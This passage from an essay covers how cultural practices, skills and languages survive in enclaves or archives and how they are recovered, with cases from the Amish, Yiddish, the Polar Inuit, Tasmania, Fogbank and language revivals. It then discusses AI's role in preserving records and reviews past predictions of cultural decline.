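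Live performance avoids much of the problem because the audience can watch the work being done. The concert company Live Nation drew 98 million people to its events in 2019 and 151 million in 2024. Most of that growth probably has nothing to do with AI, since the company expanded and people were eager to go out after the pandemic. But it shows that people with nearly every recording on their phones will still pay a great deal to attend in person. Musicians, actors and comedians can make a living from live performance, but it helps novelists less, because the audience at a bookshop reading doesn't see the book being written.

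## Enclaves that kept practices the majority abandoned

An enclave is a group that keeps a practice after the surrounding majority has dropped it. Most countercultures recruit adults but fail to keep their children. An enclave can last much longer if it raises children who keep the practice, though it may not help outsiders recover it.

### Surviving and spreading again

In biology, a refugium is a place where a species survives while conditions elsewhere become unsuitable for it. *Managing Climate Change Refugia for Climate Adaptation* describes how species survived the last ice age in refugia and then spread from them to recolonise the land. Wardell-Johnson, Yates and colleagues (2012), in *Refugia*, include both survival and later expansion in their definition, but say only that species can "potentially" expand from a refugium.

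Practices that survive only in an enclave often don't spread again. Similarly, a species confined to a refuge may die out there. The dove tree once grew in Japan, but in the wild it survived only in the mountains of China. *Potential effects of climate change on geographic distribution of the Tertiary relict* describes this history and notes that a refugium can be the last place a species survives before extinction. The dove tree did spread again, because plant collectors sent its seeds to Europe around 1900 and gardeners liked it.

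*Bio-Cultural Refugia* (2013) applies the idea of a refugium to places where people remember older ways of farming and pass them on. Such places meet the survival condition, but they do not guarantee that outsiders will have the motive or the means to adopt those practices.

### How the Amish choose their technology

The Old Order Amish, the largest Amish branch, are North American Christians who travel by horse and buggy. The total Amish population grew from about 318,000 in 2017 to 421,200 in June 2026, according to the Young Center for Anabaptist and Pietist Studies' *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026). Hardly any Amish are converts. Couples have five or more children on average, and at least 85 percent of the children join the church as young adults.

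If Amish couples have five children and 85 percent of them stay, every two parents add 4.25 new members. Retention could fall to about 40 percent before the numbers began to shrink, ignoring people who die young or never marry. However, the count leaves out Amish groups that drive cars, so it would also drop any congregation that took up driving. This makes the figures a poor guide to how often Amish groups give up the old way of life.

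The Amish accept some new devices. Each congregation, generally 20 to 40 households, has its own mostly unwritten rules, called the *Ordnung*. Members review them twice a year before communion, which is held only if they broadly agree. Often a few people start using a device before there is a rule about it, and the ministers watch how it affects families and neighbours.

Most Amish are allowed to ride in cars but not own them, because car owners could easily live and work far from one another. Around 1910, Amish leaders in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, banned telephones from homes, but they later let families share one in an outdoor shed. A farmer can still call the vet, but it is easier to chat with a cousin in person.

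Few other populations of this size decide together which technologies to live with. Congregations have found smartphones, which fit in a pocket, much harder to control than cars or power lines, which everyone can see.

The Amish rarely try to spread their way of life, but they could help others recover parts of it. Amish workshops still make horse-drawn ploughs and sell them to outsiders, so a farmer who wanted to go back to horses could buy new equipment and find someone who knows how to use it.

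### Yiddish without its secular speakers

Before the Second World War, about 11 million people spoke Yiddish, the Germanic language of Eastern European Jews. Many were secular, and they had daily newspapers, theatres, socialist parties and modern novels in Yiddish. The Nazis and their collaborators murdered about five million Yiddish speakers. Stalin's government closed Yiddish institutions and had leading writers shot in 1952. In the United States, immigrants' children switched to English, and in Israel the state promoted Hebrew.

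Hasidic Holocaust survivors, who were strictly Orthodox (Haredi) Jews, rebuilt their communities in places such as Brooklyn. Many kept Yiddish as the language of home and boys' schools, partly because it set their children apart from secular neighbours. Most estimates of the number of Yiddish speakers today fall between half a million and a million, and nearly all parents who raise children in Yiddish are Haredi.

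Yiddish survived among Hasidic Jews, but most of the culture that secular speakers had built in it did not. Hasidic schools have little reason to teach novels that mock rabbis. The language has also changed. Zoë Belk, Lily Kahn and Kriszta Eszter Szendrői reported in 2020 that Hasidic speakers in London had lost grammatical case and gender within two generations. A little of this Yiddish has spread outside the enclave. The course that the language app Duolingo launched in 2021 used a Hasidic pronunciation, so secular learners now pick up that accent.

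An enclave keeps the practices its members value, which may not be the ones outsiders later miss. If most people stopped writing essays without AI, there is no reason to expect that the Amish or the Hasidim would have kept up the secular essay.

### Ballads and kayaks

Cecil Sharp had spent years collecting folk songs in England, mostly from old people. In 1916 he went to the Appalachian Mountains, where Olive Dame Campbell had already been collecting ballads that settlers had brought from Britain. Over three years, Sharp and his assistant Maud Karpeles spent 46 weeks there and wrote down about 1,600 tunes from 281 singers, many of them young.

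Sharp's books and people from the mountains both helped spread the songs. Jean Ritchie, whose older sisters had sung for Sharp in Kentucky, moved to New York, became a leading figure in the American folk revival, and in 1952 went to Britain and Ireland to trace her family's songs. But most people in the revival learned the ballads from books, records or performers, and the habit of singing them at home spread less widely than the songs did.

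Sharp also made Appalachia look more like a refuge for old practices than it was. He was searching for English songs and mostly passed over hymns, banjo tunes and Black musicians. The region already had railways, coal mines and mail-order catalogues.

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland recovered more basic tools that they had lost. When the explorer John Ross met them in 1818, they had no kayaks, bows or leisters, the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) says they remembered these tools but couldn't work out how to make them. Explorers in the 1850s and early 1860s counted only 100 to 140 Polar Inuit.

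The Polar Inuit regained lost skills from migrants who came from Baffin Island, in what is now Canada. *Living in an oasis* (Jeppesen, Appelt and colleagues, 2018) describes how Qillarsuaq fled north after two killings there. Some 50 to 60 people left Pond Inlet, and most died on the way. About 16 reached the Polar Inuit in the 1860s, according to *Introducing the North Water* (Hastrup, Mosbech and Grønnow, 2018). One of them, still alive in 1903, recalled teaching their hosts to build kayaks, shoot with bows and spear salmon. The newcomers in turn adopted the local sledge, which was better than theirs.

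A generation later there were about 220 to 250 Polar Inuit. The kayaks and bows probably caused much of this growth, though the migrants also added to the population and European ships brought useful goods.

Researchers disagree about how the skills disappeared. Boyd and colleagues blame an epidemic in the 1820s that killed the older people who had them. That can't explain the loss of kayaks, which were already missing in 1818, and Ross's interpreter heard that the people who could build them had died many years before. Mathiassen, in *Ethnology of the Greenland Eskimos*, thought the tools had been absent for several hundred years, probably for lack of wood. But *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century* (2015) gives a surprisingly recent date for a kayak found nearby and argues that local people kept using kayaks until shortly before colonial times.

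The broad Baffin Island kayak came back first, rather than the slender Greenland one, although Boyd and colleagues report that the design moved back towards the Greenland type over the next half-century. This case is also a warning about isolation, because the cut-off group lost the skills, as some models of small populations predict, while its better-connected neighbours kept them.

### Why some separation helps

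Too much contact also has a downside. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) had 144 students in France play a computer game in groups of six. Each player had 72 attempts to make a remedy for a virtual virus by mixing three ingredients at a time. Certain mixtures unlocked better ingredients along two separate lines, A and B. To get past the third level, players had to combine ingredients from both lines.

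In 12 groups, all six players saw one another's remedies after every attempt. In the other 12, the players worked in three separate pairs for the first 36 attempts and then took turns visiting other pairs.

| | Reached level 3 on line A | Reached level 3 on line B | Reached both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected groups | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| Partly connected groups | 92% | 67% | 58% |

The fully connected groups led early because everyone copied whoever was doing best. But once all the members of a group were working on the same line, starting on the other meant a lower score, so nobody did. These groups found their best remedy after 35 attempts on average, less than halfway through the game.

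Separation helped only because it ended, since the successful groups needed the visits to combine what different pairs had found. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs had happened to follow the same line. The game was also designed to reward combining discoveries. In an earlier experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, players could move from any solution to any other, and better-connected groups did better.

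Players in the game also could not forget a skill. Derex and Boyd warn that small, isolated groups outside the laboratory lose more of what they know, so some middle level of contact is probably best. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) reach the same conclusion in *Divide and conquer*. A population in which everyone consults the same few AI systems looks much like the fully connected groups, and enclaves could supply some of the missing variety if they occasionally let visitors in.

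### What AI threatens

Enclaves that last tend to have five things: enough members, control over schooling, barriers to leaving, an economy of their own, and a state that tolerates them. AI doesn't obviously threaten the first or the last, though both can fail without it. The Shakers, a celibate American sect that relied on converts, shrank from several thousand members in the nineteenth century to a handful. EBSCO's *Amish Culture* lists American laws that exempt the Amish from military drafts, social security and school attendance until sixteen. States can withdraw such exemptions. In 2024 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the state had to draft Haredi men. Groups such as Japan's hidden Christians survived without tolerance, but they suffered terribly.

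AI could make leaving an enclave much easier. An Amish teenager who leaves has eight years of schooling and few contacts outside. A chatbot could discuss doubts she wouldn't dare raise at home and later help her study for a high-school diploma. Still, the Amish could lose far more of their young people than they do now and not shrink.

AI could weaken or strengthen a strict community's control over its children's schooling. It may reach children through any device their parents overlook, but it could also write the community's textbooks, produce an unlimited supply of approved novels and check everything a child reads. The community might then hold its beliefs more firmly than ever while giving up the human teaching that made it valuable as a refuge for practices abandoned elsewhere.

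Enclaves' economies are vulnerable because they depend on outsiders. Amish builders and furniture makers sell to people who earn wages elsewhere, so they would suffer if AI cut those wages, even if they used little or no AI themselves.

A group that trades with a society that uses AI cannot stay entirely free of AI's influence. An Amish carpenter may build a table that a chatbot designed for his customer, and his bank may send him letters written by AI. Keeping the internet out of the house was evidently not enough to keep AI out of the Skver Hasidic community in New York State, where rabbis in 2023 forbade members to use it even by telephone.

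But an enclave can preserve a practice without avoiding AI entirely. If a girl learns to write from a teacher who learned from another teacher, the practice is still passed on even if AI produces her father's invoices. Using an enclave as a human baseline is harder. Amish letters differ from other Americans' letters for many reasons, including religion and schooling, so they can't show how everyone else would have written without AI.

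### Hanson's forecast

Robin Hanson, who doubted MacAskill's account of lock-in, worries instead that a culture could keep getting worse with nothing to correct it. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* explains his reasoning, from a talk he gave in 2024. Hanson thinks competition between species does more for adaptation than competition within one, and that the same is true of cultures. For most of history there were many cultures, and famine and war eliminated those with harmful norms. Now there are far fewer cultures, most change happens inside them, and famine and war are rarer. Harmful norms can therefore spread almost everywhere before anything stops them.

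His main evidence is falling birth rates. According to *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he forecasts that the population will start to fall, innovation will stop in 50 to 100 years, and the descendants of insular groups such as the Amish and the Haredim will take hundreds of years to repopulate the earth.

The two groups have roughly 2.5 million members between them. If they doubled every 20 years, they would number 80 million in a century, about 1 percent of today's world population, and some 2.6 billion in two centuries.

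Amish growth seems to be slowing. *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* gives about 5,000 Amish in 1920 and 280,000 in 2013, a doubling every 16 years. From 2017 to 2026 the doubling time was 22 years, and in the last of those years it was 28. One year's estimate is rough, and the Young Center for Anabaptist and Pietist Studies still puts the doubling time at about 20 years. After a century there would be 13 million Amish if their number doubled every 20 years, but only 5 million if it doubled every 28.

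Kevin Drum, in *I don’t think the Amish are the future of America*, attributes these groups' fertility to keeping women at home and poorly educated. If he is right, that fertility could fall quickly once women had other choices. The enclaves also rely on the majority for hospitals, roads and customers. If the majority dwindled, the enclaves would have to train their own surgeons and engineers, which takes long schooling, one of the things the Amish avoid to stay separate.

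Hanson probably also underrates the ways a society can correct itself without a rival replacing it. The share of American adults who smoke fell from 42 percent in 1965 to about 11 percent, mainly because of research, taxes and changing manners. Birth rates, his best example, have so far been much harder to shift, so this objection applies less to them than to his general theory.

He makes an exception for a future in which human-level AI arrives soon. This is a large exception, because a shrinking population could keep innovating if machines did much of the research. If human-level AI does not arrive soon, his forecast implies that AI-driven changes in the majority's culture would be temporary, because the majority itself would not last. Anything the enclaves had never valued would survive only in records, and the remaining people would have little reason to revive it.

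Hanson has suggested that people who care about modern values could found subcultures that keep most of those values but copy the insular groups' high fertility and separateness. These subcultures would also have to retain their children as members, which the American communes mostly failed to do.

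## Lost skills and languages, and what archives can restore

If neither the majority nor an enclave keeps a practice going, its recovery depends on the few people still learning it and on what others have recorded. A few learners may not be enough, because each learner copies a teacher imperfectly, and a hard skill can decay even while people are still learning it.

### Why hard skills need many learners

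*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) presents the best-known model of this decay. In the model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. Most end up less skilled than she was, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the following generation copies the best of them. In a large group, somebody will probably match her, but in a small group even the best learner may fall short, so the next generation starts from a lower level.

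Let α be how far the most likely result falls below the skill of the person copied, and β how widely learners' results vary. Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. A learner then ends up α − 0.577β below her model on average, and the best of *N* learners can expect to beat that average by β ln *N*. So in each generation, average skill changes by

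−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

This is positive only if *N* is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is seven times β, the threshold is about 616 learners. With 800 learners, skill rises by 0.26β per generation, and with 400 it falls by 0.43β. That decline is slow, and would take about 15 generations to lower the group's average by as much as an ordinary learner falls short of the person she copies.

The threshold depends heavily on α/β, which is high for skills that are hard to copy. A ratio of 5 requires about 83 learners, while a ratio of 9 requires about 4,550. Henrich didn't measure the ratio for any real skill, though he hoped archaeologists would estimate it by experiment. Without such estimates, the model can fit almost any loss after the fact.

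### The argument over Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain the loss of skills in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the rest of Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. About 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. He estimates that about 800 of them could have been learning a given skill, after leaving out children, older people and whichever sex didn't practise it.

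Tasmanians at that time used about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool 3,000 years later. Bone tools then disappeared. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period. This fits the model, in which a shrinking group can keep improving its easier skills while it loses the harder ones.

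Fish bones also disappear from the Tasmanian record about 3,800 years ago, although one archaeologist suspects that the earlier bones came from the stomachs of seals. Henrich doubts that the cold explains the missing tools. People in Tierra del Fuego, which is at least as cold and windy, made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps.

The anthropologist Dwight Read replied in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006) that Tasmanians' tools were adequate for what they did. People may drop a skill because they start getting food in another way, or because learning it takes more time than it is worth. Of the three conditions of recovery, he thinks the Tasmanians lacked the motive to keep the skills, whereas Henrich thinks they lacked the means.

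Vaesen, Collard and colleagues say in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016) that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to produce by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on making seaworthy bark canoes and woven baskets, which are harder to produce.

They also object to the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. Field studies suggest that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and in simulations where people copied only their parents, group size made no difference. Henrich had argued that learning from parents slows the change without moving the threshold. But in his equation, children who copy their parents lose no skill on average, which is a generous assumption for something that is supposed to be hard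 to copy.

Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside another explanation, such as the risk of going hungry. Only two linked larger populations to more complex culture. The link looks stronger among farmers. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) compared 40 farming and herding societies and found that the larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits. However, larger societies also tend to have more specialists, who can spend longer practising.

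Experiments give the model some support. In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues had 366 male students play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, each player watched a demonstration of a simple arrowhead or a more complex fishing net. In each of 15 rounds, he then drew either one and saw his teammates' designs and scores. Only the groups of 8 and 16 finished with tools as good as those in the demonstrations.

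In *Group size and cultural complexity*, Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. Derex (2014) answered in *Derex et al. reply* that their method treated the players as independent, although they had been copying each other. His team estimated that a lone player would have an 80 percent chance of ending up making the arrowhead. If so, the chance that nobody is still making nets is 64 percent in a pair but only 3 percent in a group of 16. Larger groups can therefore keep a hard skill simply because somebody is likely to be practising it.

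Results from other tasks are mixed. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes an experiment in which people learned tasks such as tying complex knots much better over successive generations when they could watch five earlier learners instead of one. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people who saw one earlier paper plane improved on it, while those who saw two or four did not, perhaps because they had too much to remember.

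### If AI reduces the number of learners

For a modern skill, *N* is the number of people who learn it seriously. If AI takes over most of the work in some trade and the number of learners falls from 10,000 to 1,000, then under Henrich's model a skill with a ratio of 7 would still improve, though more slowly. A skill with a ratio of 8 needs about 1,670 learners to hold steady, so it would begin to decline. The hardest parts of the trade would disappear first, and people might not notice the loss for a long time because beginners would still be competent.

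AI could also change how well people learn. If a good tutor reduced α by a fifth, the threshold for the skill with a ratio of 7 would fall from 616 learners to about 150. But if everyone had the same tutor and made the same mistakes, β would fall too. If β alone fell by a fifth, the threshold would rise to about 3,540.

These figures are only illustrations, and the criticisms of the Tasmanian case apply here too. A small profession can compensate for its size by training people longer, as violin makers do. But somebody has to pay for those years of training, and funding is hard to find if customers are satisfied with what AI produces.

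In Henrich's model, learners can copy only living people. If a film or manual let them copy the most skilled person who had ever lived, the level they started from would no longer fall with each generation. How well records can do this depends on how much of the skill they capture.

### Know-how that is missing from the records

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. Published articles described the laser in detail, but he found no team that had built one using the articles alone. Every successful team had been in personal contact with people who had already built one. Some builders failed because one wire was too long. Others had copied the layout of a working laser and kept the wire short without realising that its length mattered, so they could hardly have mentioned it in written instructions.

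In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that for this reason people could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists and Stalin gave the project top priority, yet copying the bomb took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also took longer, although several of its scientists had worked on the original.

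The Soviet delay came partly from having to produce plutonium in a country the war had wrecked, so missing know-how doesn't explain all of it. Both countries did get their bomb. The two sociologists claim only that reinvention would be much harder than people assume, and they don't rule out someone assembling a crude device fairly quickly.

The United States later had trouble remaking a secret material, code-named Fogbank, that is used in some of its warheads. The factory that made it closed around 1990, and in 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, decided to start making it again. The congressional watchdog GAO reported in 2009 that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had left. The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and the agency spent $69 million on the production problems.

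In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied having forgotten the recipe and conceded only that retirements had complicated the work. But an account from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, summarised in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, supports GAO's main point. Engineers reconstructed the process from historical records and got a purer product than before. The warheads turned out to require one of the old impurities, so the engineers had to change the process to put it back.

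All these projects had a generous budget and a clear test of success. A laser either works or doesn't, and engineers could check new Fogbank against what the warhead required. With such a test, people can rediscover missing know-how by trial and error. A lullaby has no comparable test, so a singer who has only the words and the tune may get the rhythm wrong all her life without finding out.

### Languages rebuilt from documents

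The revival of Hebrew, the most successful of any language, had more to build on than an unbroken line of readers. When Eliezer Ben-Yehuda moved to Jerusalem in 1881 and began raising his son in Hebrew, some Jews were already writing novels and newspapers in it. Jewish immigrants who spoke different languages needed a common one, and Hebrew-speaking schools gave their children a place to use Hebrew. In a census during the First World War, about 40 percent of Jews in Palestine gave Hebrew as their main language.

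Modern Hebrew, which millions of people speak at home, differs a good deal from its biblical and rabbinic sources. Most speakers have dropped some of the old throat consonants, and many everyday phrases follow Yiddish or Russian models. The linguist Ghil'ad Zuckermann considers it a hybrid and prefers to call it "Israeli", though many other linguists disagree.

Wampanoag, a language of southeastern New England, had no such community of readers. Its last fluent speakers died in the nineteenth century. In 1993 Jessie Little Doe Baird, a Mashpee Wampanoag, started a project to revive it, and she later studied linguistics at MIT. Her sources included a complete Bible translation printed in 1663 and many deeds, wills and letters that Wampanoag people had written. She used related languages to work out the pronunciation and fill gaps in the vocabulary. Her daughter, born in 2004, became the first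 native speaker in more than a century.

The last native speakers of Myaamia, the language of the Miami people of Indiana and Ohio, died in the mid-twentieth century. The linguist David Costa reconstructed its grammar from documents, the earliest of which were dictionaries that French missionaries compiled around 1700. Daryl Baldwin, a member of the Miami Tribe of Oklahoma, learned the language from such documents, and he and his wife taught it to their children at home. A centre at Miami University in Ohio now trains teachers and publishes the sources.

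Both revivals depend on what people happened to write down. A Bible and land deeds contain many words about kings and boundaries but presumably little everyday speech, and the missionaries recorded Myaamia words partly to preach. Most learners also grew up speaking English, which must affect how they speak the revived languages. These are real languages with their own jokes and slang, but parts of them are new.

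The records in Tasmania were even thinner, mostly word lists that colonial visitors had made from several languages. No single language was recorded fully enough to revive by itself. Since the 1990s, Tasmanian Aboriginal people have combined them into one language, palawa kani, which the community uses today, though none of their ancestors spoke exactly this language.

### Scripts without readers and a shrine that people keep rebuilding

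A record can also outlast everyone who could interpret it. About two dozen wooden objects from Easter Island carry rongorongo, a script made up of small figures of people, birds and plants. Slave raids in 1862 and 1863, followed by epidemics, killed most of the islanders, probably including everyone who could read the script. No one has deciphered rongorongo, and some scholars doubt that it was a full writing system.

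Other lost scripts have become readable when people could link them to a language they already knew. The Rosetta Stone had a Greek translation alongside its Egyptian texts, and Coptic, a late form of Egyptian, survived in church services. Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B, a script from Bronze Age Greece, in 1952 after realising that its language was Greek. Linear A, an older script from Crete, uses many of the same signs, but its language seems to have no known relative. Few Linear A texts survive, so many readings can look plausible.

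Carpenters at Ise in Japan have preserved the main shrines since 690 by rebuilding them on neighbouring plots, in recent centuries every twenty years. Other craftspeople remake the textiles, swords and other treasures kept inside. A carpenter can work under older colleagues at one rebuilding and direct younger ones at the next. The current buildings date from 2013, and their builders were taught by people who had done the work before.

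Civil wars stopped the rebuilding at Ise for more than 120 years in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, and when it resumed, nobody could remember the previous rebuilding. Carpenters elsewhere had gone on building in wood, which presumably made recovery much easier. Ise is also some evidence against Henrich's argument, since a fairly small group has kept up difficult crafts through long training and guaranteed work. Japan supports other crafts by paying people it designates as "living national treasures" two million yen a year, partly so that they can train successors.

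Restoring Notre-Dame in Paris required both records and practical skill. Two architects had measured the cathedral's medieval roof frame in detail five years before it burned in 2019. Their drawings gave the dimensions of the beams, but carpenters also had to know how to shape green oak with axes. Some had learned at Guédelon in Burgundy, where a project to build a castle by medieval methods has been under way since 1997, though it can't have seemed a sensible precaution when it began.

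### How good archives are as insurance

Estimating how much an archive has lost is difficult, because nobody can count books that left no trace. Mike Kestemont and colleagues (2022) borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. If many works survive in only one manuscript and few in two, there are probably many more that survive in none. The minimum number of lost works is roughly *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *f*₁ is the number of works surviving in one manuscript and *f*₂ the number surviving in two. For example, if 100 works survive in one manuscript and 50 in two, the minimum is about 100 lost works.

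"Forgotten Books" estimates that about 68 percent of medieval tales of heroes and chivalry in six European languages survive, but only 9 percent of the roughly forty thousand manuscripts that scribes made of them. Survival ranged from 38 percent of works in English to 81 percent in Irish. Irish and Icelandic scribes had spread their copying more evenly across different works, which protected the less popular ones. A culture that makes a million copies of its favourites and one of everything else is poorly protected against loss, however many copies it has in total.

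Web pages disappear much faster. In 2024, Pew Research Center reported that a quarter of the pages it sampled from 2013 to 2023 were no longer available at their original addresses, including 38 percent of those from 2013. Pew drew the sample from Common Crawl's archive, so even the missing pages had been saved, but Pew could not count pages that no archive had saved.

Much of the web's past is available to ordinary readers only through the Internet Archive, a non-profit library whose Wayback Machine saved its trillionth page in October 2025. The archive is vulnerable to attacks and lawsuits. In 2024 hackers took it offline and stole data on 31 million accounts. That same year it lost a lawsuit over lending scanned books. The case had already forced it to withdraw about half a million titles.

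AI has created a new problem for the Archive, because AI companies can collect a publisher's text from saved copies after the publisher has blocked them from its own site. Reddit announced in August 2025 that it would stop the Wayback Machine from saving most of its pages. In January 2026 the journalism site Nieman Lab counted 241 news sites that blocked at least one of the Archive's crawlers. Most of those sites belonged to the owner of *USA Today*. *The New York Times* was also blocking the Archive.

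Publishers still keep their own files, but this leaves fewer independent copies of their articles, and a publisher that goes bankrupt or quietly rewrites an old story may hold the only version. This also makes it harder to assemble the dated collections of human writing that researchers need as a baseline. National libraries with a legal right to copy websites would be less exposed to such decisions, though several let people read the copies only on their premises.

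### AI as a restorer and teacher

AI can help most where the evidence survives but people can't read it. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 turned a library of papyrus scrolls at Herculaneum into lumps of charcoal that crumble when anyone tries to unroll them. In a public competition, students and engineers trained AI models to detect ink in X-ray scans of the closed scrolls. By early 2024, the winners had revealed more than 2,000 Greek characters from a work about pleasure that nobody had read since the eruption. Specialists in ancient papyri then checked the letters.

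Filling actual gaps in a text is riskier. Google DeepMind's Ithaca, released in 2022, suggests missing text in damaged Greek inscriptions. Researchers tested it by hiding letters they already knew. Historians working alone restored 25 percent of the passages correctly, Ithaca alone 62 percent, and historians using Ithaca 72 percent. But researchers can't check its suggestions this way when the letters are truly missing. Like other models, Ithaca is also most likely to miss rare expressions.

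In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, asked people to read phrases aloud for a speech-recognition system. About 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours in ten days. The broadcaster has used the system to transcribe its archived recordings of older native speakers, so learners can search their stories. Māori still has fluent speakers who can correct the system's mistakes, and the broadcaster has kept control of the recordings.

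AI can damage the written record that a language revival would need if there aren't enough speakers to check its output. Kenneth Wehr, who managed the Greenlandic Wikipedia, found that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of its articles, many with machine translation that produced nonsense. Wikipedia is a major source of training text for small languages, so future translation systems could reproduce the errors. In 2025 Wehr asked for the site to be closed, and the committee responsible agreed. Greenlandic still has tens of thousands of speakers who can recognise these errors, but people rebuilding a language from documents have no speakers to check the text for them.

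## How past predictions of cultural decline turned out

People have warned for more than two thousand years that a new medium would ruin some part of culture, and many of these warnings are old enough to check. Six of the best known are about writing, printing, novels, recorded music, mass entertainment and television. The critics rarely said how much decline they expected or by when, so anyone checking their predictions has to decide what would count as coming true.

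### Writing and printing

In Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, from about 370 BC, Socrates tells a story in which the god Theuth offers the invention of writing to an Egyptian king. The king replies that it will make people forgetful, because they will trust marks outside themselves and stop exercising their memories.

He was right in some respects, if the test is whether people who rely on writing can do less from memory than people who don't. In the 1930s, Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded singers of epic poems in Yugoslavia, many of whom couldn't read. One of them, Avdo Međedović, produced a poem of more than 12,000 lines, about as long as the *Odyssey*. These singers composed as they went along, using stock phrases. Lord found that singers who started learning fixed texts from songbooks tended to lose this ability.

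Few people today would give up writing to get trained memory back. Nobody can recover the songs that earlier singers never wrote down, but people can relearn much of the memory skill. In a 2017 experiment, Martin Dresler and colleagues taught people an ancient technique of placing items along an imagined route. After 40 days of practice, participants remembered an average of 62 words from a list of 72, up from 26.

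The German abbot Johannes Trithemius wrote *In Praise of Scribes* in 1492 for monks who thought printing excused them from copying books by hand. *In Praise of Scribes, by Johannes Trithemius* (2014) quotes an English translation: "The printed book is made of paper and, like paper, will quickly disappear." Trithemius predicted that parchment would last a thousand years and paper two hundred at most, and he left later generations to judge whether he was right.

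Gutenberg's Bible, printed around 1455, offers a test of Trithemius's prediction. The Library of Congress estimates that about 145 copies were printed on paper and 35 on vellum, a fine parchment. According to History of Information's *Gutenberg Prints the 42-Line Bible*, 48 copies survive, 12 of them on vellum. So about a quarter of the paper copies and a third of the vellum ones have lasted more than 550 years. Under History of Information's own estimate of 135 paper copies and 45 vellum ones, the two survival rates are equal. Trithemius was wrong about this paper, though much of the wood-pulp paper that printers adopted in the nineteenth century does crumble.

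Trithemius did not oppose printing. Benecchi (2024), in *Édition, traduction et commentaire du De laude scriptorum de Jean Trithème*, notes that he had the treatise printed in 1494, and that 19 of the 53 editions from the same printer were his own works. Brann (1979), in *A Monastic Dilemma Posed by the Invention of Printing*, describes him as one of the technology's most vigorous supporters. He mainly defended copying as good for monks, partly because working slowly through a text fixes it in the mind. Monks mostly stopped copying, but the skill survived. In 1998 a Benedictine abbey in Minnesota commissioned a complete Bible handwritten on vellum, which calligraphers finished in 2011.

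### Novels and recorded music

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes how eighteenth-century critics warned that novels caused reading addiction, recklessness and immorality. Leipzig banned Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* for fear that readers would copy its hero's suicide. A century later, American newspapers blamed cheap "dime novels" for youth crime, according to Pessimists Archive's *Too Much Too Much*.

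A lasting rise in vice or suicide among novel readers would have proved the critics right, but nobody measured either at the time. Their general fear of novels now looks mistaken, and parents today worry that their children read too few. The narrower fear that readers would imitate what they read has more support, because researchers have found that suicides can rise after prominent news coverage of one. In Vienna, suicides and suicide attempts on the subway fell by more than 80 percent over the course of 1987, after newspapers changed how they covered them.

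In *The Menace of Mechanical Music*, the bandleader Sousa (1906) wrote that it was "simply a question of time when the amateur disappears entirely". He reasoned that children who could hear music without practising would stop practising, and that their teachers would lose their pupils. He also expected village bands to vanish.

Taken literally, Sousa's prediction that recorded music would make amateur musicians disappear was wrong. In a 2003 Gallup poll, 54 percent of American households had someone who played an instrument. Sousa also couldn't imagine a phonograph inspiring anyone to develop technical skill, but many rock guitarists learned by copying blues records.

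A weaker version of the prediction, that a smaller share of people would play, is harder to check because there is no comparable survey from 1906. American piano sales peaked at about 365,000 in 1909 and are now around 30,000 a year, though people also buy many electronic keyboards. Most town bands faded away, while school bands grew. Sousa was probably right that music at home would depend less on a family member being able to play.

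### The culture industry

In *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947), the German philosophers Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer argued that film, radio and magazines had become a single industry that made all culture alike. They thought its products left audiences passive and unable to imagine a different society.

If they were right about sameness, popular works should have become more alike as the industry grew. Two large studies of pop music reached different results. Joan Serrà and colleagues (2012) examined 464,411 recordings from 1955 to 2010 and found that melodies and harmonies had become more predictable and the range of sounds narrower. Matthias Mauch and colleagues (2015) examined about 17,000 American chart hits from 1960 to 2010 and found no steady decline in variety. It reached a low in 1986 and then recovered. Both studies cover only music released after the book appeared, so neither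 can compare music before and after the industry took over.

The prediction of passivity looks worse, since the generation that grew up with mass entertainment protested in large numbers in the 1960s, and some of the German protesters had read Adorno. But Adorno and Horkheimer had argued that the industry absorbs rebels by making them part of what it sells. If protest and obedience both fit the theory, no outcome could count against it. Sahoo's idea of memetic capture has the same problem.

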